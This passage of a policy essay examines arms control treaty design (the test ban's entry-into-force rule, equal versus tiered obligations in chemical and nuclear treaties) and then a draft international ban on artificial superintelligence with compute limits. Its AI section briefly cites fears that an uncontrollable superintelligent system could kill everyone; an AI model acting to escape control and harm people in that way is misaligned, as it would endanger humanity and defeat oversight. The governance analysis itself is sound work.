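The monitoring network already operates, even though the treaty is not in force, because the treaty requires it to be ready when it takes effect. In November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to build the network, and they fund the Commission according to the UN scale of contributions. The Commission's 2018 budget was $132 million. By March 2019, according to Carlson, 297 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories had been certified. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Funding is now a weakness, since without a treaty in force no one can compel states to contribute. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that funding problems threaten the monitoring.

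The moratoria have held as well. North Korea is the only state known to have set off a nuclear explosion since 1998, and its last was in 2017. But the moratoria are national policies that a government can drop without breaking any treaty, and since 2025 there have been threats to resume testing.

Carlson looks for a firmer obligation in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention. A state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it enters into force, unless the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. All five nuclear-weapon states declared in 2016 that a nuclear test would defeat the object and purpose of the test ban. But the United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention, and it is unclear whether it accepts this rule as general law. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed the test ban, so the rule doesn't bind them. For states that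 have ratified, the duty applies only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed".

Carlson argued after 22 years that the delay was not undue, because the monitoring network was being built and the ratifiers were still trying to bring the treaty into force. After 30 years, with one state having withdrawn its ratification, a government that wanted to test would have a stronger case that the delay is undue. By prolonging the delay, the list therefore weakens even the provisional duty meant to apply until the treaty enters into force.

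The signatories cannot conduct on-site inspections until the treaty is in force. An inspection needs the approval of at least 30 members of the treaty's Executive Council, which will not exist until then. The Commission has trained inspectors and run field exercises, but it has no right to send inspectors into a country. There is also no conference of parties to judge whether a state has cheated.

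### Four ways around the list

Carlson's paper examines four ways to give the whole treaty legal force without the missing ratifications. One is a new treaty with the same text but a different Article XIV. A shorter version would only declare that the CTBT is in force among the parties, which would avoid reopening the rest of the text. Either would need new signatures and, in many countries, new ratification. Some current ratifiers might never complete that process, and the world could end up with two overlapping test bans. *The Strategist*'s article raises a similar worry about any change to a 65-state rule, that existing ratifiers might not sign again and the norm would then look weaker than it does now.

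The CTBT's conditions for entry into force cannot be changed through its amendment procedure, because that procedure applies only once the treaty is in force. Governments got around a similar obstacle in 1994, when they adopted a separate agreement that rewrote the seabed-mining part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea before that convention took effect. But they did so to bring in industrial states that had been holding out, whereas amending Annex 2 would allow the test ban to take effect without its holdouts.

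A waiver is legally the most promising of the four options. The ratifiers would declare, by a protocol or a resolution, that they no longer insist on all 44 ratifications. Carlson reasons that this takes nothing from states that have not ratified, since they would remain unbound, and that the ratifiers may give up a protection that exists for their benefit. If they then convene the Executive Council and behave as parties, the treaty's legal status will come to match their practice. But the negotiators considered a waiver in 1996 and left it out, so a court might conclude that they rejected it. Carlson answers that today's ratifiers are free to interpret the article differently.

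Carlson's own condition is harder to satisfy. He wants consensus among all the ratifiers, since a state that ratified on the understanding that 43 others would be bound cannot be forced into a treaty that binds fewer. Requiring consensus would give 179 states a veto, up from 44. Ratifiers are friendlier to the treaty than holdouts, but France and Britain would have to accept inspections that the United States, China and Russia did not. Carlson thought it highly unlikely in 2019 that anyone would go ahead without the United States, which also pays a large part of the budget.

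Provisional application has the best record in practice. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, the states that negotiated a treaty may agree to apply it before it enters into force, and governments applied the GATT, then the world's main trade agreement, on that basis for 47 years. Austria proposed something similar for the CTBT in 1995. The United States objected that provisional arrangements would lack the legal force to deal with a suspected violation, because an inspection would depend on the suspect's cooperation. Carlson holds that provisional application is fully binding on those who accept it. That answers the objection only for states that have accepted it, and most of the states likely to be suspected have not. He expects that an agreement to apply the CTBT provisionally would also have to go through the UN General Assembly, because the Assembly adopted the treaty.

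Carlson concludes that none of the four is realistic for the treaty as a whole. He prefers a smaller step, in which willing states provisionally apply only Article I, the ban itself. This needs no inspectors, council or budget, and each state could join when it was ready. But the first volunteers would mostly be states that the NPT already bars from testing. The step would add something only if France and Britain joined, and even then it would not change the position of the other seven nuclear-armed states. A Security Council resolution against all testing would apply to every state, but the United States, Russia and China could each veto it.

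All of these repairs need the agreement of governments that have already finished negotiating the text. Ramaker could have put his fallback into the draft in June 1996, while those governments were still negotiating, and the 75 ratifications it required were in place by March 2001. A drafter who must name particular states can include a similar fallback during negotiations by setting a date after which the states that have ratified may bring the treaty into force without the others.

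## Judging whether equal obligations win participation and compliance

Supporters of nondiscriminatory treaties often argue that governments join and obey them more readily than treaties that sort states into classes. Only a few treaties provide evidence on this claim. Most of them also gave governments other reasons to join, which have to be separated from the effect of equal terms.

### What membership totals hide

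If equal terms attracted states, the CWC should have clearly more members than the NPT. The two have almost the same number.

| Treaty | Same ban for every party? | Parties | Notable states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWC | Yes | 193 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea |
| NPT | No | 191, counting North Korea | India, Israel, Pakistan |
| CTBT | Yes | 179 (not in force) | China, India, Russia, United States |
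| TPNW | Yes | 75 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

The CWC and the NPT each have 189 members of the United Nations as parties. The CWC has two more parties overall because the Cook Islands and Niue joined it in their own names but do not count separately under the NPT. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and the other parties have never settled whether it did. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans nuclear weapons outright for every party, has 26 signatories in addition to its parties, according to nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026).

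The CWC gained parties faster than the NPT. Fifteen years after entering into force, the CWC had 188 parties. The NPT had about 130 at the same point, when the UN had about 160 members. But the NPT's first fifteen years fell during the Cold War, and it had no equivalent of the CWC's automatic restrictions on trade with non-parties.

Argentina and Brazil also objected to the NPT for decades, calling it discriminatory, but they joined in 1995 and 1998 without any change to its text. By then civilian governments had replaced the generals in both countries and had opened their nuclear plants to each other's inspectors. Their objection may have been sincere, but it no longer stopped them from joining once neither country wanted to keep the option of a bomb.

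Membership totals also count every state equally, whatever it gave up by joining. Of the CWC's 193 parties, 185 had no stockpile to destroy. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025), 62 parties, almost a third, still have only part of the national legislation the Convention requires, or none. It is more useful to ask why states that had something to lose joined one treaty and refused another.

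### India inside one treaty and outside the others

India ratified the CWC on 3 September 1996, a week before the General Assembly adopted the test ban over India's objections. The same government therefore accepted one equal ban and rejected another at almost the same time.

India's stated reasons for its positions on three treaties are consistent. It has refused the NPT since 1968 because the treaty divides states into two classes. It refused the CTBT as unequal in its effects because the ban came with no duty to disarm. Indian diplomats have regularly praised the CWC as a model because it applies to everyone and eliminates a whole class of weapons.

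Joining also embarrassed India. In August 1992 it had signed a joint declaration with Pakistan in which both promised never to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical weapons, and few outsiders believed it had any. In June 1997 it declared a stockpile of more than a thousand tonnes to the OPCW. A government that meant to cheat could have stayed silent, but India declared its stock and destroyed all of it under inspection by March 2009.

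The rival explanation is that India gave up chemical weapons because it could do without them, but wanted nuclear ones. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. Under the NPT, only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, so China qualified, but India would have had to renounce the bomb permanently. Discussing the treaty in parliament in 1968, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi named national security as one of the considerations that would guide India. Chemical weapons offered little protection against a nuclear-armed neighbor. India's large chemical industry would also have suffered from the CWC's restrictions on trade with non-members if India had stayed out.

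Both explanations predict that India would join the CWC and refuse the NPT, so those two decisions don't favor either one. India's refusal to join the CTBT is slightly more informative. That treaty bans testing for every state, so the refusal shows that an equal prohibition is not enough to win participation. But India can argue that a freeze on testing favored the states that had already tested.

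The TPNW is a better test, because it contains the duty to disarm that India said was missing from the CTBT. India took no part in the negotiations and has not joined. It says it would prefer a verified ban negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, where India and the other nuclear powers could each block agreement. The refusal is easy to understand, because equal obligations cannot make a state as secure as its main rivals if those rivals stay out, and India would be disarming while China and Pakistan, which have not joined either, kept their weapons.

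India has also accepted inequality in its own favor. In 2008, after India lobbied hard, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of states that export nuclear technology, exempted it from a rule against most nuclear trade with countries that do not put all their nuclear plants under inspection. No other state outside the NPT has such an exemption. This suggests that India objected mostly to its own lower status. It doesn't prove that the objection was a pretext, because a government can resent a rule and still seek an exception to it.

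Security explains more of India's choices than equality does. But if the CWC had let the United States and Russia keep some of their chemical weapons, Indian critics would have had an easy argument against joining, and India would have had the obvious alternative of keeping its own thousand undeclared tonnes.

### Egypt and Israel

Egypt has made the opposite choice. It ratified the NPT in 1981 as a state without nuclear weapons, accepting the lower tier of an unequal treaty, but refuses to join the CWC.

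Egypt refuses to join the CWC until Israel joins the NPT. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, though it neither confirms nor denies this. Egyptian governments argue that Arab states should not give up chemical weapons while Israel keeps a much more powerful arsenal. For this reason, the Arab League urged its members not to sign the CWC when it opened for signature in January 1993. Some Arab states signed at once anyway, and all the others except Egypt joined over the next twenty years, including Saudi Arabia in 1996, Jordan in 1997 and Syria in 2013.

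Israel signed the CWC the day it opened for signature but has never ratified it. Its officials have said that ratification depends on what its neighbors do, and for years neither Syria nor Egypt had joined. Israel also has reason to worry about a challenge inspection of its nuclear site at Dimona, because managed access would limit what inspectors saw but would not keep them out.

Each government is thus waiting for the other to act, but on a different treaty. Egypt compares the two countries' whole military positions, and the CWC can equalize only one part of them, so improving its text would not help. Since 2019 the UN has hosted a conference on ridding the Middle East of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together, but Israel does not attend.

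Skeptics see Egypt's condition as a bargaining position or as cover for an old stockpile. Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s and has never opened its sites to OPCW inspectors, so outsiders cannot verify what it still has. Its position has achieved little in more than thirty years: Israel has not changed its policy, and the other Arab states gave up the boycott. Even if the condition is sincere, it shows that equal terms can fail to attract a state that takes equality very seriously.

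The other two absences have less to do with fairness. North Korea is thought to have thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons and would have to admit inspectors if it joined. South Sudan became independent only in 2011. The OPCW invited its foreign minister to the conference of November 2025, but he could not travel to The Hague.

### Equal terms that no nuclear-armed state accepts

The TPNW is structured much like the CWC. It names no particular country and prohibits every party from developing, testing, producing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. A state that has them may join first and destroy them afterward, by a fixed deadline. In 2022 the parties set that deadline at ten years at most, with a possible extension of five, the same limits as in the CWC. Governments adopted the treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. It entered into force in January 2021 after 50 ratifications,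 which could come from any states.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and none has joined it. No member of NATO, whose defense policy relies on American, British and French nuclear weapons, has joined either. In 2017 those three governments said they did not intend ever to join, arguing that the ban ignored the security conditions that made deterrence necessary.

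The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. The parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), the parties challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", called on all other states to join, and expressed alarm that states were relying more on deterrence and modernizing their arsenals.

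Consensus is easier to reach when the governments that would object are absent. Almost all of the TPNW's 75 parties had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, so the new ban added fairly little to their duties. The conference president, Xolisa Mabhongo, represented South Africa, the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. But South Africa dismantled them around 1990, when the Cold War was ending and the apartheid government was preparing to give up power, long before the TPNW existed.

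Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons as disreputable as poison gas, so that banks, voters and allies put pressure on the states that have them. They do not expect quick accessions. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 preceded the CWC by almost seventy years, so five years is too short to test whether this will work. But it is enough to show that identical obligations, a fair destruction period and an easy entry-into-force rule do not by themselves bring in a state that relies on the weapon.

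### Syria's violations

Syria, the CWC's worst violator, joined under American and Russian pressure and to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). By then, the treaty had been open to Syria on equal terms for twenty years.

Within months of Syria joining the convention, its forces were dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns. The Trench's *Remarks at the CWCC webinar on ‘Reinforcing the Norm Against Chemical Weapons’* describes this as the first use of chlorine on the battlefield since the First World War. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed dozens of people, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation blamed the Syrian government. Syria and Russia rejected the finding.

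Syria had also left much out of its declaration. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, OPCW teams visited 19 sites, 15 of them previously undeclared. By November 2025 they had enough information to treat at least two of these as sites Syria should have declared. In May 2026 they found 42 undeclared aerial bombs, and in August they verified the bombs' destruction (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). This was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria.

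The other parties reacted slowly. In late 2017 Russia used its veto in the Security Council to end the joint investigation. The OPCW's members have no veto, and in June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organization's own staff identify attackers. In July 2020 the Executive Council told Syria what it had to do to return to compliance. Syria did not do it, which the UK government criticized in *96th session of the executive council of the opcw*, and France proposed a penalty. In April 2021, seven years after the first chlorine attacks, the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions.

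The suspension did not change how Assad's government behaved, and it ended because that government fell. Syria was supposed to be reinstated after a report that it had completed the steps set in 2020. In November 2025 the Director-General said that it had not. The Council still restored Syria's rights in July 2026, a month before the 42 bombs were gone, citing a "significant change in circumstances". Qatar's proposal had 66 sponsors, the most for any draft decision in the OPCW's history, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026). The members evidently treated the suspension as a judgment on Assad, and many did not want to punish his successors for weapons they had inherited.

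### Toxic chemicals in Ukraine

The evidence from Ukraine is narrower. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed the tear gas CS in grenade and soil samples that Ukraine had collected along the front. Two laboratories tested each set independently, and the OPCW was satisfied that nobody had tampered with the samples. Ukraine had asked the OPCW only to identify the chemicals, not who had used them.

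In November 2026 Ukraine circulated its own investigation to the other parties. It lists more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russian forces used munitions with riot control agents or other toxic chemicals, and details one in which a drone dropped a grenade into a trench in September 2024. On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and said the next steps should include identifying the perpetrators (Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, 2026).

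Russia denies using banned munitions. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy said the 79-page report was based on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. In July 2026 the Russian state outlet Vesti reported Russia's claim that Ukrainian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent, on 6 January and 17 April. No outside party has verified the figure of 14,000 or the Russian claim, but the laboratory results give the Ukrainian case firmer support.

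Russia has not faced a penalty like Syria's, although it lost its Executive Council seat in 2023 and has failed to win one back. Factors other than leniency toward a great power could explain the difference. Investigators had named Syria's forces as the attackers, and sarin is far deadlier than tear gas. A fairer comparison would need an OPCW finding that Russia was responsible, but no state has yet asked for a full investigation into who did it, and the OPCW cannot start one on its own initiative.

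Part of the problem is in the treaty. Parties may keep riot control agents for their police and must declare which ones they have, but the OPCW does not routinely inspect how the agents are used. This gap is the same for every state, though it is most useful to an army at war.

Most parties obey the Convention, some at great cost. Japan is still digging up and destroying shells its army left in China by 1945. By October 2025 it had recovered 170,762 items, and the OPCW had verified the destruction of 133,659. Small states also use the treaty's procedures, which let any party question any other. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania formally asked Sudan to explain allegations that it had used chemical weapons.

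The unequal NPT has a similar record. The International Atomic Energy Agency has found six of more than 180 states without nuclear weapons in breach of their inspection agreements (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria). One of the worst known violations of any arms control treaty was of an equal one, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor it, then ran a huge secret biological weapons program for about two decades. The treaty had no inspectors. Verification and the prospect of being caught seem to affect compliance more than equal wording does.

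### Statistical and survey evidence

Arms control treaties are too few, and the weapons they cover too different, to compare statistically whether equal or tiered obligations attract more members. Larger studies therefore address related questions.

*Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?* (2013), by Thomas Bernauer, Anna Kalbhenn and colleagues, used data on more than 200 global environmental treaties to test which provisions went with wider membership. Treaties with precise obligations tended to have fewer members, but those with monitoring and enforcement provisions did not. Treaties that provided assistance tended to have substantially more. This suggests that the CWC's bargain, in which developing countries accepted inspections and expected technology in return, was a practical way to attract members. However, the study did not measure whether treaties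 gave all parties the same duties, and states may think differently about weapons than about pollution.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a very successful environmental treaty with tiered obligations. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and later a fund to pay their costs, and every member of the UN has ratified it. Unlike the NPT, it favors the weaker states. Unequal terms therefore do not necessarily deter governments, and their effect depends partly on who gets the better deal.

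Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu studied the NPT in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Simply comparing members with non-members is misleading, because states with no interest in nuclear weapons are the most likely to join. They tried to correct for this statistically and still found that states that had ratified were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Such corrections depend on measuring a government's prior intentions, which is difficult. If the result is right, a tiered treaty can restrain the states in its lower tier, but we cannot infer from this result whether an equal treaty would have restrained them more.

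*What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020) surveyed 1,005 American adults about fairness. It distinguished equality, which means the same treatment for everyone, from equity, which means shares that match what each has contributed. Some respondents cared about equality, some about equity and some about both. Their concern for equity helped explain their views on how allies should share the cost of defense.

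The CWC's identical ban is fair by the first standard. By the second, people may also ask whether each state's burden suits its position, as France did in 1987 when it complained that equal destruction would hurt states with small stockpiles. But this is only an analogy, because the survey covered one country and one dispute and did not ask about nuclear or chemical weapons. It also measured the views of ordinary Americans, who do not decide whether a state such as Egypt joins a treaty.

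### Whether strong states gave up only what they could spare

The strongest reason to doubt that equal terms explain the CWC's success is that chemical weapons had little military value for the states that held most of them. Troops with masks and protective suits can survive a gas attack, though they fight more slowly. Wind and temperature make the effects hard to predict, and the weapons are dangerous to store. The United States and Russia also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Gas was most useful against people without protection, such as Iranian infantry in the 1980s or Syrian civilians.

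On this view, the equal ban favored strong states because they hardly needed chemical weapons, while weaker states were giving up what some called the poor man's atomic bomb. Egypt makes much the same complaint.

Treaties on other weapons support this explanation. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans antipersonnel mines on the same terms for all, and more than 160 states joined it, but the United States, Russia, China and India did not. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave because of the threat from Russia, which the treaty had never bound. The treaty's obligations were still equal, but mines had become more valuable to countries on Russia's border.

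The low military value of chemical weapons does not fully explain why states gave them up. The American government fought for years to keep some and build new ones, so it did not consider them worthless until quite late. Several smaller holders had fewer alternatives than the great powers and still disarmed. South Korea destroyed its 605 tonnes although North Korea never joined the convention, but it had an American security guarantee, which again suggests that security mattered.

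Unequal terms may also do damage that membership figures don't show. Brazil joined the NPT but has long declined to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives nuclear inspectors wider access, and its 2008 defense strategy tied any further restrictions to progress on disarmament by the nuclear powers. A state given the worse terms can obey the original treaty and still refuse every improvement to it. Resentment is only part of Brazil's reason, since it also wants to protect its enrichment technology and its nuclear submarine project. Still, the CWC included routine inspections of civilian industry in the original treaty, and it is hard to imagine Brazil or Indonesia accepting them if Washington had kept 555 tonnes of nerve and mustard agent.

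Equal terms therefore probably matter most to governments that could do without the weapon but do not want to be treated as second-class members. There are many such governments, and a treaty needs their votes and their cooperation on inspections and trade. A state that believes its survival depends on the weapon will first want to know what its rivals are doing and whether anyone can verify it.

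## Writing the rule of a universal AI prohibition

Proposals for a universal AI prohibition would ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), which does not exist yet. ASI means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Supporters of a ban fear that nobody could control such a system and that it might kill everyone, whichever country built it, so exempting any state would leave the danger in place. They also doubt that a partial ban would last. The campaign group PauseAI argues that countries will not risk their competitive advantage by stopping while others continue, and it wants every UN member to sign a treaty.

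The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the technology is safe and controllable. It has more than 71,000 signatures, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that five Nobel laureates signed it. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have since introduced bills for a ban (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 British MPs and peers backed one of the bills, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed looser limits, shared among AI companies, that could relax as safety methods improve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence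 to Keep Humans in Control*).

### Article I and what it bans

A treaty, unlike a statement or a national bill, has to work for 190 governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that has long warned about superintelligence. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up if both the United States and China stopped.

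Under Article I of the draft, each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" ASI by any means. It must also prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so, and may not permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes this article as modeled on Article I of the NPT. The comparison is slightly odd because the NPT's first article binds only the nuclear-weapon states, which promise not to hand their weapons to others. The MIRI draft puts the same duty on every party, so its core ban is much closer to Article I of the CWC.

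The draft has two weaknesses that would be easy to fix. The November 2025 text has "does not develop" where a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has "shall not develop", the usual language of legal duty. Other articles of the November text use "shall", so a government could argue that the difference is deliberate and that Article I only describes what parties do. The draft also does not prohibit reservations. When a treaty is silent on them, general law allows any reservation compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, so a state might try to join with a higher training limit for itself.

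Defining ASI is a harder problem. Article II defines it as any AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system against that standard, and a government could always deny that its project would meet it. The draft therefore makes the ban depend, in practice, on the numerical limits in Article IV. If a state exceeds them without authorization, the other parties may presume that it is trying to build ASI.

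### The limits in Article IV

Developers train an AI model by running huge numbers of calculations that adjust its internal values, called weights. The draft counts these calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP). It distinguishes initial training from post-training, which is any later training that refines the model. All further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training.

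| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free of oversight |
| From 10^22 up to the limits below | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Initial training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

In the monitored band, a party must submit its training code and data before it starts training, and may use only techniques on an approved list. It also needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. This inequality comes from how the treaty would operate rather than from the ban itself.

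Sixteen Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI calculates that they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Larger clusters would have to be in monitored facilities, so a university could experiment freely on a small cluster but could hardly use it to cross the upper limit in secret.

Companies have already trained models with far more computation than the upper limit allows. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before training. They chose a low limit because they do not know how much training computation would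 make a model dangerous.

A limit on computation alone would not work for long, because training methods improve. The draft's commentary cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match an earlier run that used 81 times as much computation. Article VIII therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, along with work on better AI chips. This ban also applies equally to every party, though it matters most to those that are behind.

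### The carve-outs

The treaty's technical body may authorize exceptions for medical technology, self-driving cars, model safety tests and anything else that its Director-General considers safe. An exception can allow a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP or make approval the default in the monitored band. Article VIII separately permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modeling, if it does not advance general abilities.

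These exceptions apply to activities, not states, as do the CWC's exceptions for peaceful uses of toxic chemicals. They will mostly help countries that already have car makers and drug companies, but any party may apply. The exceptions are risky because they are so open-ended. The CWC caps a party's most dangerous chemicals at one tonne, whereas the draft sets no limit on the size of an exempt training run and lets an official add new purposes, subject to a veto by the treaty's council. A very large model trained on medical literature may gain general skills, which would make it as hard to tell from a banned model as a peaceful nuclear explosion is from a bomb test. It would be safer to list the purposes in the treaty, cap the size of exempt runs and publish the reasons for each approval.

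### A proposal modeled on the NPT

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" and calls it a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that an international agency had found to be regulating AI safely. The agreement would set no common ceiling on training. In a companion proposal, the United States and its allies would train the most advanced models together. Belfield thinks the international agency would more likely begin without China than with it.

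The agreement would sort states by their conduct, which makes it fairer than the NPT. No country can now join the NPT's upper tier, but a country could pass an AI inspection at any time. But a handful of allied countries control the supply of AI chips. The chips also go out of date within years or even months, so a buyer could not stockpile them and would repeatedly need the sellers' approval. Belfield counts this as an advantage because it gives states a reason to keep complying.

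Belfield concedes that critics may see the same "unfair divide" as in the NPT, and that large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it. He replies that American export controls already restrict chip sales around the world, and that the agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access. The agreement would therefore improve on the controls, but a few governments would still decide who may build advanced AI. The MIRI draft avoids this by denying the most advanced AI to everyone.

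### Existing models and chips

No state has superintelligence, so none would have to destroy anything under Article I. But some countries have models and chips that put them far ahead of others, and the draft lets them keep both. In this respect the draft is a freeze like the test ban.

According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the number must be higher now. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so anyone can download a copy and no government could recall them all. The draft lets people keep using these models and bans only large-scale retraining. It reflects a judgment from August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence closer. Models have become much more capable since then, so negotiators would have to revisit that judgment.

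Chip owners may likewise keep their chips and run existing models on them under monitoring. The draft requires certified destruction only for chips that an owner wants to discard, so that nobody can secretly repair and reuse them. MIRI's team considered requiring the destruction of working chips too, but decided against it because existing AI is useful, they think monitoring can work, and the right to keep chips gives countries a reason to join.

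They defend the low training limit by pointing to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits below the size of existing fleets. But that treaty also made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, which it listed by name. The MIRI draft has a limit below existing models without a duty to scrap any. (The naval treaty was no model of equality either, since it allowed Japan a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States.)

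The freeze would also give developers who expect a ban a reason to finish their largest training runs before the treaty enters into force, because any model that exists on that day would be lawful, whatever its size. France and China similarly finished their last nuclear tests before signing the test ban. A drafter could reduce this incentive by protecting only models completed before an earlier date, such as the opening of negotiations.

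### Two states under the same cap

Suppose companies in State A already run models trained with 10^26 FLOP, while the largest model in State B was trained with 10^23. Both states join the treaty on the same day.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model before the treaty | 10^26 | 10^23 |
| Largest new model it may train | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Largest model of its own it may run under the MIRI draft | 10^26 | 10^24 |
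| Largest model of its own it may run if old models must go | 10^24 | 10^24 |

The treaty narrows the gap. A's best model used a thousand times as much computation as B's best model before the treaty, but only a hundred times as much as B may now use. B can also reach this cap fairly cheaply. On MIRI's assumptions, a thousand H100s would take about 12 days, and the chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. The same cap applies to any new model A trains, but A can keep selling access to its existing model, which is larger than any B is allowed to train.

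A model built with a hundred times as much computation is not a hundred times as capable, and better methods can make up for less computation. If methods kept improving threefold each year, B could match A's old models in a little over four years without exceeding the cap. The ban on research is meant to prevent this progress, because A could use the same methods to build even more capable models. The research ban would therefore do more than the cap to preserve A's lead.

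This choice affects whether a state that is behind can catch up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a scenario in which the treaty caps only computation, at roughly what a single American data center contributes to one of today's largest training runs, and methods continue to improve. A state that had been well behind would be on roughly equal footing with the leaders once it had enough chips to reach the cap. Under the MIRI draft, B could reach the cap and still be well behind.

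A's advantage would probably shrink somewhat as its models' knowledge went out of date. A could update them by post-training, but Article IV limits each run to 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the original computation. The article has no rule on whether repeated runs on the same model are added together, and ten approved runs would total 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could refuse repeated runs, but a cumulative limit in the text would settle the matter.

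### A duty to delete and dismantle

A rule on the CWC's pattern would have to deal with the old models and the chips directly. It might read:

1. Each Party shall declare, within 30 days of this Agreement's entry into force for it, every AI model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP that it or anyone under its jurisdiction holds.
2. Each Party shall delete all copies of such models within two years, and shall never afterward retain, use or transfer one.
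3. Each Party shall dismantle, under international inspection and within ten years, every cluster of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents.
4. The Party with the most chips shall begin. No other Party need dismantle any until those with more have come down to its level.

The fourth paragraph replaces the CWC's equal percentages with the order France wanted in 1987, in which the largest holders go first. Under these rules, A and B would end up with the same limits on what they may have as well as what they may build.

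A universal AI prohibition would be enormously expensive. Chemical weapons had little use outside war, but people use AI models every day. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares the roughly $10 billion market for the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol phased out with Nvidia's value of $4 trillion. An annual market and a company's market value measure different things, but the AI industry is clearly much larger. The US Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, and a hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips alone cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices.

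In return, the world would gain time. Scher and colleagues estimate that without chips or the factories that make them, a country that broke the treaty might take a decade or more to build what it needed. If the chips were still in place, it might move quickly. Their draft relies on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to compensate for the shorter delay.

Inspectors could verify much of the dismantling. Chips have serial numbers and sales records, and large data centers are visible from space and use as much power as a town. But clusters of fewer than a hundred chips would be hard to find. MIRI's team also thinks smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

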